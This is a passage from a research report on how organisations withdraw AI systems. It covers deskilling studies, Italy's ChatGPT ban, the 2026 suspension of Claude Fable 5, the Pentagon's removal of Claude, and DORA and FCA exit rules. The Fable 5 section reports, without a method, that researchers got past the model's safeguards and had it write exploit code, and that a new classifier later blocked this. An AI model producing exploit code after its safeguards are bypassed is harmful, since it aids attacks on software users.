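The best evidence on skills people already had comes from colonoscopy. As the doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel, an AI marks possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination.

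Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). This fall of six percentage points, or about 21 per cent, looks like deskilling within three months.

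But nobody randomised the doctors or the periods, so something else may have changed in those six months. A different mix of patients could make a large difference to the result. In a Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 per cent of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The Polish decline remained after statistical adjustment, but this can only correct for differences researchers recorded. The review calls the result an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence on the question.

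The Polish doctors also still had the AI, using it in some examinations and not in others. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, who ran the Norwegian trial, measured what happened after the AI was removed. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

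| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. On average, the examinations in the last phase took place about six months after those in the AI phase for the inexperienced doctors, and about four months after for the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. If so, detection would be worse for a period after this kind of tool was withdrawn and then recover, and a hospital could plan for that by allowing longer examinations or second checks in the first weeks.

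This is the most reassuring result available, but it is weaker than one would expect from the number of colonoscopies. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing. The inexperienced doctors clearly benefited, but they were still learning, and two years of growing experience could hide a loss. No group of trainees worked through the same period without AI, so the trial can't show whether these doctors learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. By a rough conversion, the trial's margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

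Two other studies also found no harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Three years of extra experience might also explain this. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, using existing records, so one or two gifted trainees could have produced the difference.

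The colonoscopy studies suggest that permanent skill loss after a few months of AI use is unlikely, but that a temporary decline is quite possible. In these studies, the AI marks possible polyps while the doctor still operates the camera and examines the bowel. A doctor who spent those months approving an AI's finished reports would get much less practice.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

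At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Economists used records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries who still had access during the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on over 8,000 programmers to study Italy's ban on ChatGPT in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release (a version of a program ready for others to install) fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. Italians also searched much more for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of hard-to-block connections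 to the Tor anonymity network. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had spent the two days getting round the ban. If so, output recovered because people regained access to ChatGPT, and the recovery isn't evidence that they could work without it.

The pair later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which has a larger sample and a different result. It compared over 36,000 users across four working days before the ban and four after it began, and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced users closed fewer of the problems reported in their projects. One explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave novices code with faults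 they couldn't recognise. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that a ban today would be unlikely to make novices more productive.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 per cent relative to the other countries, and afterwards it returned to its earlier level. The weekly estimates show no steady adjustment during the ban. Output was down 8 per cent in the first week, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth, though only the first of these falls is statistically clear.

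All three papers use a baseline from when programmers already had ChatGPT, so a fall from that level measures the benefit they lost. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare output during the ban with output before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and even then four months is little time for an experienced programmer to forget anything. The 6.4 per cent figure also doesn't measure the effect of losing AI altogether, because other tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether such substitutes and VPNs affected their results and concluded that they made little difference.

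Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italian programmers took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the statistical evidence is weak. They conclude that AI helps people acquire skills, which seems to contradict the trial with Trio, but they count a language as acquired when someone first uses it in a project. By that measure, the four engineers who left all their coding to the AI would have acquired Trio, despite scoring 39 per cent on the quiz.

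### Unwilling or unable?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment in August 2025 on how AI affects experienced programmers' speed (METR 2026). The 57 participants, who had a median of ten years' experience, submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. An earlier study with the same basic design had found that AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer. The new estimates suggested a modest speedup, but METR considered them unreliable, largely because programmers did not want to work without AI.

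Some developers declined to join METR's study because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thought that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, so The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* overstates it by presenting it as a flat refusal. METR believes that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed, but it attributes most of the change to developers expecting more from AI.

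None of this shows that the programmers had lost the ability to work without AI. One compared doing too much "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People used to Uber can still walk, and the programmers' dislike of working without AI is irrelevant to whether it can be withdrawn.

Programmers' reluctance to work without AI may reflect how much slower they would be. One study participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If those numbers are right, an employer that withdrew AI would need ten programmers to do the work of one on such tasks, which is scale dependence even though every programmer is still competent. The numbers may be wrong, since METR has found that programmers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable. Reluctance can also lead people to resign, so a software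 firm that withdraws AI while its competitors keep it may lose the staff it was counting on to do the work instead.

METR's difficulty will also affect future research on withdrawal. The people who depend most on AI are the least likely to volunteer to do without it, so a trial with volunteers will tend to make withdrawal look easier than it is. Programmers who have never used AI are also becoming harder to find for a comparison group. An organisation can avoid part of this problem by testing how well its staff work before it installs an AI, since it can't reconstruct that baseline afterwards.

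### When the staff have gone

In all of these studies, the people who lost the software were still there to do the work. The results can help estimate how much work each person gets through without AI and how much of it is good enough, but not how many people an organisation has left, which may matter more.

If the insurer had kept 120 handlers and their correct output fell by 21 per cent, the size of the Polish decline, it would need 32 more people to reach its minimum service. If it had let 80 of them go, it would need 80 more people, even if the other 40 were as skilled as ever. A careful trial of those 40 could show no loss of skill, and the insurer would still be unable to withdraw the system at short notice.

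The studies also cover much less time than organisations take to change. The students used AI for a few sessions and the Polish doctors for three months. Even in the three-year study, the doctors kept their jobs and the hospitals kept the equipment and routines for working without AI. An employer that has relied on a system for ten years may have dropped the old software, moved to smaller offices and stopped training newcomers. Researchers can't reproduce those changes by briefly switching off an assistant. They would have to study an employer that had tried to rehire the 80 former handlers to find out whether they would come back and how long they would need to become useful again.

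## AI and automated systems that were removed

Few organisations have removed an AI system after relying on it for years, and even fewer have let researchers study the effects. The two best-documented removals of 2026 involved Anthropic's Claude models and followed orders from the US government. Anthropic carried out the first in an evening, while the Pentagon took 220 days to carry out the second. Users moved to another AI in both cases, so the evidence on what happens when people have to do the work themselves again comes from older, smaller cases.

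### Fable 5: gone in an evening, back in 19 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

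The order to bar foreign nationals reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) logged the cut-off with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9.58 pm and was unavailable by 9.59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. This is hard to reconcile with the 90 minutes in the Axios headline that Perez cites. Perhaps the 90 minutes started later, or Anthropic cut off accounts in stages, since Willison was testing only his own. Either way, customers had a few hours' warning at most.

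Users saw an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available along with Anthropic's other models. People who had been chatting with Fable 5 only had to pick another model from a menu. Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That many people may have had access to it, but after only three days they could easily go back to whatever they had used the week before.

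Businesses that had built the model into their own software had more to do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to look for every tool that called either model, including through another supplier's service. They also had to check whether a customer contract, an internal policy or a regulator required them to validate a substitute before switching to it. The firm thought companies were especially exposed if their software automatically adopted the newest model. Such a company could have been running on Fable 5 by 12 June without anyone having decided to use it.

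Businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region could still use Opus 4.8 or a rival's model during the 19 days, so the trade press article *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) overstates their loss when it describes them as "locked out of their AI infrastructure" for the full period. The organisations using Mythos 5 had a stronger case that their loss was irreplaceable, since Anthropic says that no other model is as effective at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The government let a set of American organisations resume using it on 26 June. But they too had used it for only three days before losing it, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that selected partners had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April.

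The availability of substitutes made the withdrawal easy, but it may also have made it pointless. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had reported. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, anyone who followed the advice in the error message moved to a model that could do what had alarmed the government.

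The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse than before and had basic biology questions blocked. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance, and after an introductory period they had to pay for it separately.

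So a customer who had planned to wait out the suspension got back a more restricted product on different terms. The company that could reinstall its AI for $4 million was assuming that the same system would still be for sale.

OpenAI's customers avoided this kind of disruption. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The public had to wait for the model, but nobody had to stop using it, which is the advantage of early control that Collingridge described.

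### The Pentagon's moving deadline

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. Ma (2026) explains in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that the Pentagon got longer because so few AI companies could work in classified settings. Officials already knew that leaving would be hard, which is partly why they allowed so much time. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, and until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

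Six months from that announcement was 27 August. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo that gave 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a second memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

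Much of this extra time went on paperwork. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, 132 days after the ban was announced, asking them to report all uses of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that learned of the deadline from this letter had 54 days left. A contractor that needed 100 days to replace Claude could have met the deadline if it had heard in February, but not if it first heard in July. The test for whether withdrawal is possible should therefore count the notice period from when the people who must do the work hear about it.

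Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm can depend on a model that it never bought and that its software doesn't name. Breaking Defense points out that just making an accurate list of these uses could be complicated. Until an organisation knows which of its systems depend on the model, it can't estimate how long restoring them will take.

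### Why replacing a model took months

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", which the magazine estimates takes minutes. But staff then had to get the replacement through security reviews and reconnect it, one piece at a time, to everything they had built around Claude. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

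The contractor who expected certification to take 12 to 18 months seems to have been too pessimistic, since the Pentagon declared the whole removal finished in just over seven months. The Pentagon may have shortened the reviews, or the estimate may have applied only to the most complicated systems. If it did shorten them, part of the difficulty of switching came from its own rules, which it could relax, unlike a private firm bound by an outside regulator's rules. But shortening the reviews risks missing faults in software that people use to plan military operations.

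Users also had to learn a new model's weaknesses. Someone who has worked with Claude for months knows roughly which of its answers need checking. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This is a small case of skill dependence, where the skill is supervising one particular product. Switching suppliers makes some of that knowledge useless even if the new model is better, and it hurts the most expert users most. None of the officials who described the changeover gave error rates for it, so Kahn's concern is plausible, but nobody has tested it publicly.

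### Resistance, or sensible waiting?

Many users did not want to stop using the AI. One IT contractor said in a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it, but thought the change wasteful. These accounts, and the deliberate slowness of the staff and the agency official, suggest that some of the 220 days were due to reluctance rather than difficulty.

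But delay could also be sensible. Contractors had to choose between switching fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Anthropic was suing, and a judge could have made agencies and contractors undo much of that work. The courts did disagree. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to the wider government restrictions, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban by two votes to one on 25 September. Under Dixit and Pindyck's theory, many firms facing that much uncertainty should wait.

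Companies with more to lose by keeping Claude moved sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and begun replacing it. The start-ups depended on Pentagon contracts and presumably had few systems to change. Starting a replacement is much easier than finishing one, but their faster start suggests that an organisation's size and motives affect how quickly it switches suppliers at least as much as the technology does.

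### When did the Pentagon actually stop?

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that the move was about 90 per cent complete. He said all the work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

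In the BBC's report of 5 October, which MyJoyOnline republished, several people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been "widely used" in recent days for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran. They described it as embedded in Maven, where analysts fed satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. These accounts contradict the idea that only a remnant was left, but they don't directly refute Michael's claim that Claude had left Maven, because the BBC does not say whether or when it had done so by then.

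Both accounts could be partly true. Michael didn't say what his 90 per cent was a percentage of. If nine of ten systems had moved off Claude but the tenth did half the work, his figure could be accurate even though analysts still saw Claude in wide use. He was also speaking about classified systems, and the BBC's sources may have meant others. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since Michael wanted the removal to look easy and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have wanted Claude to stay.

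The Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Claude until the BBC asked, and nobody outside the department has confirmed it. The 220 days are therefore the time between two announcements. The last user may have stopped before or after the second announcement, and most users probably stopped well before it.

There is equally little evidence on how well the replacements work. Michael said that people using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Months earlier, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the explanation offered was that the government's unclassified platform had no agents and no connection to email, which a better model wouldn't fix.

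### Neither removal tested life without AI

The two removals differed in nearly everything that affects how hard it is to leave.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | 3 days | More than a year |
| Who had to act | The supplier | The customer and its contractors |
| Time allowed | Hours | Six months, then extended |
| Time taken | Under 5 hours | 220 days, by the official account |
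| What users moved to | Older Claude models or rivals | Rivals' models, after security reviews |
| Outcome | Restored after 19 days, with new limits | Still withdrawn |

Anthropic measured its withdrawal by when it stopped answering requests, and the Pentagon by when its staff no longer needed the answers, so the gap between their times does not show that a supplier can withdraw a model hundreds of times faster than a customer can. If Anthropic had cut off the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, the switch-off would also have been quick, but the department would then have spent the following months, starting with the attack on Iran the next day, finding out what it could do without Claude.

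That never happened, because Claude kept running. The Pentagon used its notice period to install other models, and Fable 5's users had another model within minutes, so tolerance time probably never started in either case. The staff who went back to searching data in Excel are a small exception, but the official who mentioned them did not say how much slower they were or what they missed.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and should have several. Having several models should make the next switch of supplier quicker, but it will not help analysts who have forgotten how to sort through drone footage themselves.

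### The accountants who had to take the work back

A Finnish company provides better evidence on returning work to people, although its software was much simpler than Claude. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of this firm, which had almost 1,000 employees and provided IT and financial services. For over a decade it had used a specialised program to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that a company keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its useful life and report the result to the tax authorities. The program did nearly all of this work.

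In 2015, managers decided to replace both this program and the general accounting system with a single new one, which did not automate fixed assets unless someone modified it. The accountants had to make the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found that they had lost some of the necessary expertise. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), makes the stronger claim that the accountants, and therefore the firm, had become unable to carry out the process without the software.

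People can know what a process is without knowing how to do it. An accountant may be able to explain what it means to write off an old machine but be unable to work through the entries. The first kind of knowledge is easy to check in conversation, so when a manager asks staff whether they understand the process, they may confidently and truthfully say yes even if they couldn't perform it.

The loss of skill stayed hidden while the program was running because nobody had to do the task themselves. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this loss "latent" and explain it as a vicious circle. As people rely more on the software, they and their organisation grow complacent. They pay less attention to what it is doing, stop keeping up their own knowledge and check its results less carefully, which erodes their skill. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep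 origin of things".

The accountants recovered slowly, by relearning the calculations while doing the work. The researchers began their interviews in November 2016, at least ten months after the decision to drop the program, and the people who dealt with fixed assets still found the manual work cumbersome and thought mistakes likely. Nobody tested how accurate their work was, so the interviews don't show whether they were right to worry or were already competent but not yet confident.

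Even so, the firm withdrew the software and carried on. By the time-based test, this was a costly withdrawal and not an impossible one, despite the claim that the firm was unable to do the work. The firm probably had more tolerance time than a hospital would, because an accountant can often correct a wrong depreciation figure later, although serious errors in tax reports can bring penalties and, in extreme cases, prison. It probably also helped that the rules are written down, so staff could look up what they had forgotten, and that the supplier was still selling the software and advice on accounting for fixed assets, so the firm could have bought back the ability it had lost.

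Many AI deployments do work that nobody has fully described in writing. People can relearn tax rules from the written text, but nobody has written down everything an experienced radiologist sees in an X-ray. If the last people who can do such work forget how, their successors will have no manual to learn it from.

The study's evidence is detailed but thin. It draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, including some at the software's supplier. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the program, and only two of them worked on fixed assets. The researchers had no record of how well the accountants did the work before the program arrived. After a decade of automation, some of them may have been learning it properly for the first time rather than relearning it. The researchers also discussed their explanation with other professional accountants, which can show whether it sounds right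 to people in the field but not how quickly skills fade.

The firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard, according to *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). He may well be right. The program saved years of tedious work, and the firm got into trouble because it removed the program without first checking what its staff could do without it. A month of trial calculations before the switch would probably have exposed the problem while the old program was still there to correct their answers. Rinta-Kahila accepts that people will go on relying on such technology. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, he says the remaining choice is which skills to keep, and gives airline pilots as an example of people who need to keep theirs.

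### Reversing the job cuts, keeping the AI

In two of the best-known AI reversals of 2025, the companies changed their staffing plans but kept using AI, so neither case was a withdrawal in this sense. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, but began recruiting people again after its chief executive conceded that service quality had suffered. Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot and planned to cut dozens of customer-service jobs, but abandoned the cuts after the staff's union challenged them.

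The two companies changed only their estimates of how much human work the AI had made unnecessary. Their cases are still relevant to withdrawal because a company that rehires staff rebuilds part of its fallback. Rehiring was also fairly easy for both. Many people can learn to answer questions about a payment or a bank account in a few weeks, and the Australian bank changed its mind before its staff had time to forget how to do the work. Neither example shows that an insurer could easily replace 80 handlers if each new one needed 180 days of training.

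A company might correct such a mistake early because customers who can't reach a person complain at once. The Finnish accountants were forgetting how to calculate depreciation, but no customer would have complained about that, because the program was still calculating it correctly.

### What public bodies gave up

*Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (Redden et al., 2022) examines 61 automated systems that governments and public agencies paused or cancelled. The reasons included doubts about whether a system worked, legal challenges, and criticism from the public and the press.

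Sixty-one cancellations are good evidence that governments sometimes remove such systems, but weaker evidence about how much agencies depended on them. The harm a system did, or the law it broke, explains why an agency wanted to stop using it, but not how its staff managed afterwards. Many public-sector systems also only score or flag cases, and officials still decide them. An agency that removes a fraud score can check files at random or check fewer of them, and people still receive their benefits. Removal would be much harder if the system decided every claim by itself and the agency had let its caseworkers go.

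The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is one of the best-documented cases. According to Frimpong, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

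The authority could stop using the algorithm, but doing so did not restore anyone's home or family. The harm came from using the system, not from withdrawing it, and from officials who the inquiry found had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The case shows that withdrawal can be possible but come too late to repair the harm.

### What stays behind

Frimpong uses "AI debris" for everything that an AI system leaves in an institution after its removal. One kind is capability debris, the loss of human judgement. The other five he lists are distrust of the institution, unassigned responsibility for repairing the damage, distorted records, procedures that still assume the AI exists, and unremedied harm to particular people. Two of these five could make a fallback fail even in an organisation that has kept enough skilled staff.

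A removed system can leave distorted data behind. Suppose a benefits office removes a biased fraud model but leaves its old risk scores in the files. A caseworker who opens a file and sees "high risk" may treat the family with suspicion, not knowing that the label came from the discredited model. If the office later trains a new model on those files, the new model may learn the same bias. To finish the withdrawal, the office has to trace which entries the old model wrote, which it can do only if somebody kept a record of them.

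Procedures can also make an AI hard to remove. An organisation may have redesigned its work around the AI's output, with forms that require a score or rules that send a case to a senior colleague only when the score is high. Without the AI, nobody fills in the score, and difficult cases may never reach the people who should see them. Frimpong suggests testing for this by asking whether the workflow still depends on the AI's output. Rewriting procedures is usually cheaper than training people, but an organisation that discovers the problem after switching the AI off has to rewrite them while cases pile up.

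His argument is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often these problems occur. One of his two cases is Amazon's recruiting tool, and he admits that nobody has published an independent account of how it affected hiring after Amazon dropped it. He relies on what is known about habits and institutions in general to infer that the tool had lasting effects. He also considers the missing record significant, since journalists reported the tool's bias in detail but almost nothing about what followed. He has a fair point about the record, but the gap is equally consistent with Amazon's recruiters having quickly forgotten the tool.

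Frimpong also proposes a protocol for removing AI systems. An organisation would preserve the system's outputs and logs, check its data and procedures, test what staff can still do, and name someone responsible for the remaining problems. The main obstacle, as he recognises, is that an organisation that follows the protocol candidly produces evidence that others can use against it, while competitors that don't do so avoid the embarrassment. If the protocol were voluntary, the organisations most likely to adopt it would be those with the least to hide. He therefore expects it to work only if regulators or large customers impose it and protect honest reports from punishment, as aviation does.

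### The removals that left no record

All of these cases ended with the system gone, except Fable 5, which came back. They don't show that organisations can always leave an AI system if they have to, because organisations that believe they can't leave usually don't try, and there is then no removal to study. The easiest removals also tend to go unrecorded, because a clinic that cancels a chatbot subscription and notices no difference has nothing to report.

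Suppose 100 organisations want to withdraw an AI system. Sixty could do so easily, 30 with great difficulty and ten not at all. The ten discover this while planning and keep their systems. Journalists or researchers write about three of the 60 easy withdrawals and 15 of the 30 difficult ones. Anyone who collected the published cases would find 18 withdrawals, all successful and 15 of them difficult. Withdrawal would wrongly appear to be nearly always difficult and never impossible.

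The most informative cases are those in which someone removed a system regardless of whether its users could manage without it. Fable 5 would have been one if it had been in use for longer, because the government ordered its removal without considering who depended on it. The Pentagon's ban also came from above, but the officials who imposed it twice adjusted the deadline to account for how hard it was to comply.

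The Finnish firm may be the best example, although the study of it included only 18 interviews. Its managers didn't know that the accountants had lost the skill, so the loss couldn't have deterred them from removing the program. Had they known, they might have kept it, and the loss would have stayed hidden. Managers at other firms may also be unaware of such a loss because they have never tried a removal, and they would avoid one if they knew.

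Researchers could learn more about the missing cases from plans for removal than from completed removals. An organisation that considers removing a system but keeps it often records why. The NHS review that reportedly found Palantir "too disruptive" to remove is one such record, as are any requests for exemption from the Pentagon's ban. These records have their own bias, because departments that like their software tend to exaggerate their need for it.

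## How laws and regulators test whether a system can be withdrawn

Anyone judging a Pentagon unit's request to keep Claude had to decide whether the unit couldn't manage without it or only preferred it. Financial supervisors and judges face a similar question about other systems, and their rules set different thresholds for need.

### "No viable alternative"

The Pentagon's memo of 6 March, which set the first 180-day deadline, allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, adds that exemptions were reserved for "rare and extraordinary circumstances". A unit therefore had to show both that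 the work was vital and that it had no other way to do it. Cost alone would probably not have been enough, because an expensive alternative could still be viable.

Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who signed the memo, wrote that only she could grant an exemption. Each applicant had to send her a "comprehensive risk mitigation plan". Such a plan explains how a unit would limit the danger of keeping Claude, but doesn't show that the unit has tried to work without Claude. Davies could have asked for that evidence, but the published wording doesn't require it.

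That wording also doesn't specify whether the alternative has to be another AI. Analysts could search through the data by hand, but whether that is a viable alternative depends on how much slower the work can be. Whether a use qualifies also depends on the date. In March, when Claude had no rival on the Pentagon's classified systems, almost any vital classified use might have qualified. By September, the same unit would probably have failed the test. An exemption based on a missing capability should therefore have an expiry date.

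Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests", but for a different reason. Contractors had to certify that they had removed Anthropic's products, and Turner thought many would struggle to prove, for example, that their software contained no open-source code from the company. Such a contractor might manage well without Claude but would have trouble proving it was gone, and the exemption doesn't cover that problem.

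### Exit plans for banks and insurers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the outside IT services they rely on, and Shelby points out that these include AI. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming "the continuity and quality of services provided to clients".

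Read literally, this standard is much higher than minimum service. The insurer with 40 claims handlers needs 120 to avoid irreparable harm, but it would need 200 to leave its AI supplier with no loss of service.

In practice, a bank would more likely buy a rival's AI than go back to working without AI, and DORA allows that. A firm's plan must show how it would move the service to "alternative providers" or "reincorporate" it "in-house", and running a model on the firm's own computers counts as in-house. A bank can therefore have an excellent exit plan even if nobody there could do the work without AI.

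DORA also requires contracts for important services to include a "mandatory adequate transition period". The supplier must keep the service running during this period while the customer moves, which it can't do if it has collapsed.

The firm writes its own exit plan, which it must document, test "sufficiently" and review periodically. A bank could meet the testing requirement with a serious trial migration or, if its supervisor is lenient, with a meeting where managers talk through the steps.

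Before signing a contract, a firm must also consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable". The EU's three financial supervisory agencies make a similar judgement for the whole sector when they decide which suppliers are critical enough to need direct oversight. They consider "the lack of real alternatives, even partial", and, separately, how hard it would be to move data and work elsewhere because of "significant financial costs, time or other resources". These two criteria clearly distinguish an impossible switch from a costly one.

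The difference has little effect, though, because both considerations count towards the same designation. DORA also lists time among the things that make a switch costly, although a bank that needs a year to move and has only a month can't move at all. The alternatives it describes are other suppliers. Its listed measures of how replaceable a supplier is don't include whether a bank has kept people who can do the work by hand, even though this makes the bank safer.

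### How long a service can be down

British financial rules focus on the service rather than the supplier. *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, requires a firm to identify its important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and "ensure it can remain within" that tolerance during a "severe but plausible disruption". The FCA (2021) defines the tolerance as the most disruption that clients or the financial system can take before any more could cause "intolerable harm".

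According to *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023), a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the FCA uses "intolerable harm" to mean harm from which consumers can't easily recover. That is a lower threshold than irreparable harm, so a firm's impact tolerance should normally be shorter than its tolerance time. A firm that stays within its impact tolerance then has some margin before the damage is permanent.

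A firm can pass the test with a rival's model, an old rules engine or people on telephones, as long as customers get the service. It may also resume a reduced service, similar to a minimum service, when that would do more good than waiting for a full repair. A short tolerance leaves fewer options. A bank that can suspend payments for only two days has no time to choose, buy and check a rival's system, so it needs a second model already connected or staff who can do the work.

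The evidence requirements are in some ways stricter than DORA's requirements for an exit plan. A firm must list the people, processes and technology behind each service. It must also test whether it could cope with disruption, and the FCA expects it to consider the loss of an outside supplier, a technology or "key people" in those tests. The board approves a written record of the results, which the firm must keep for at least six years and give to the FCA on request. The FCA can then require changes.

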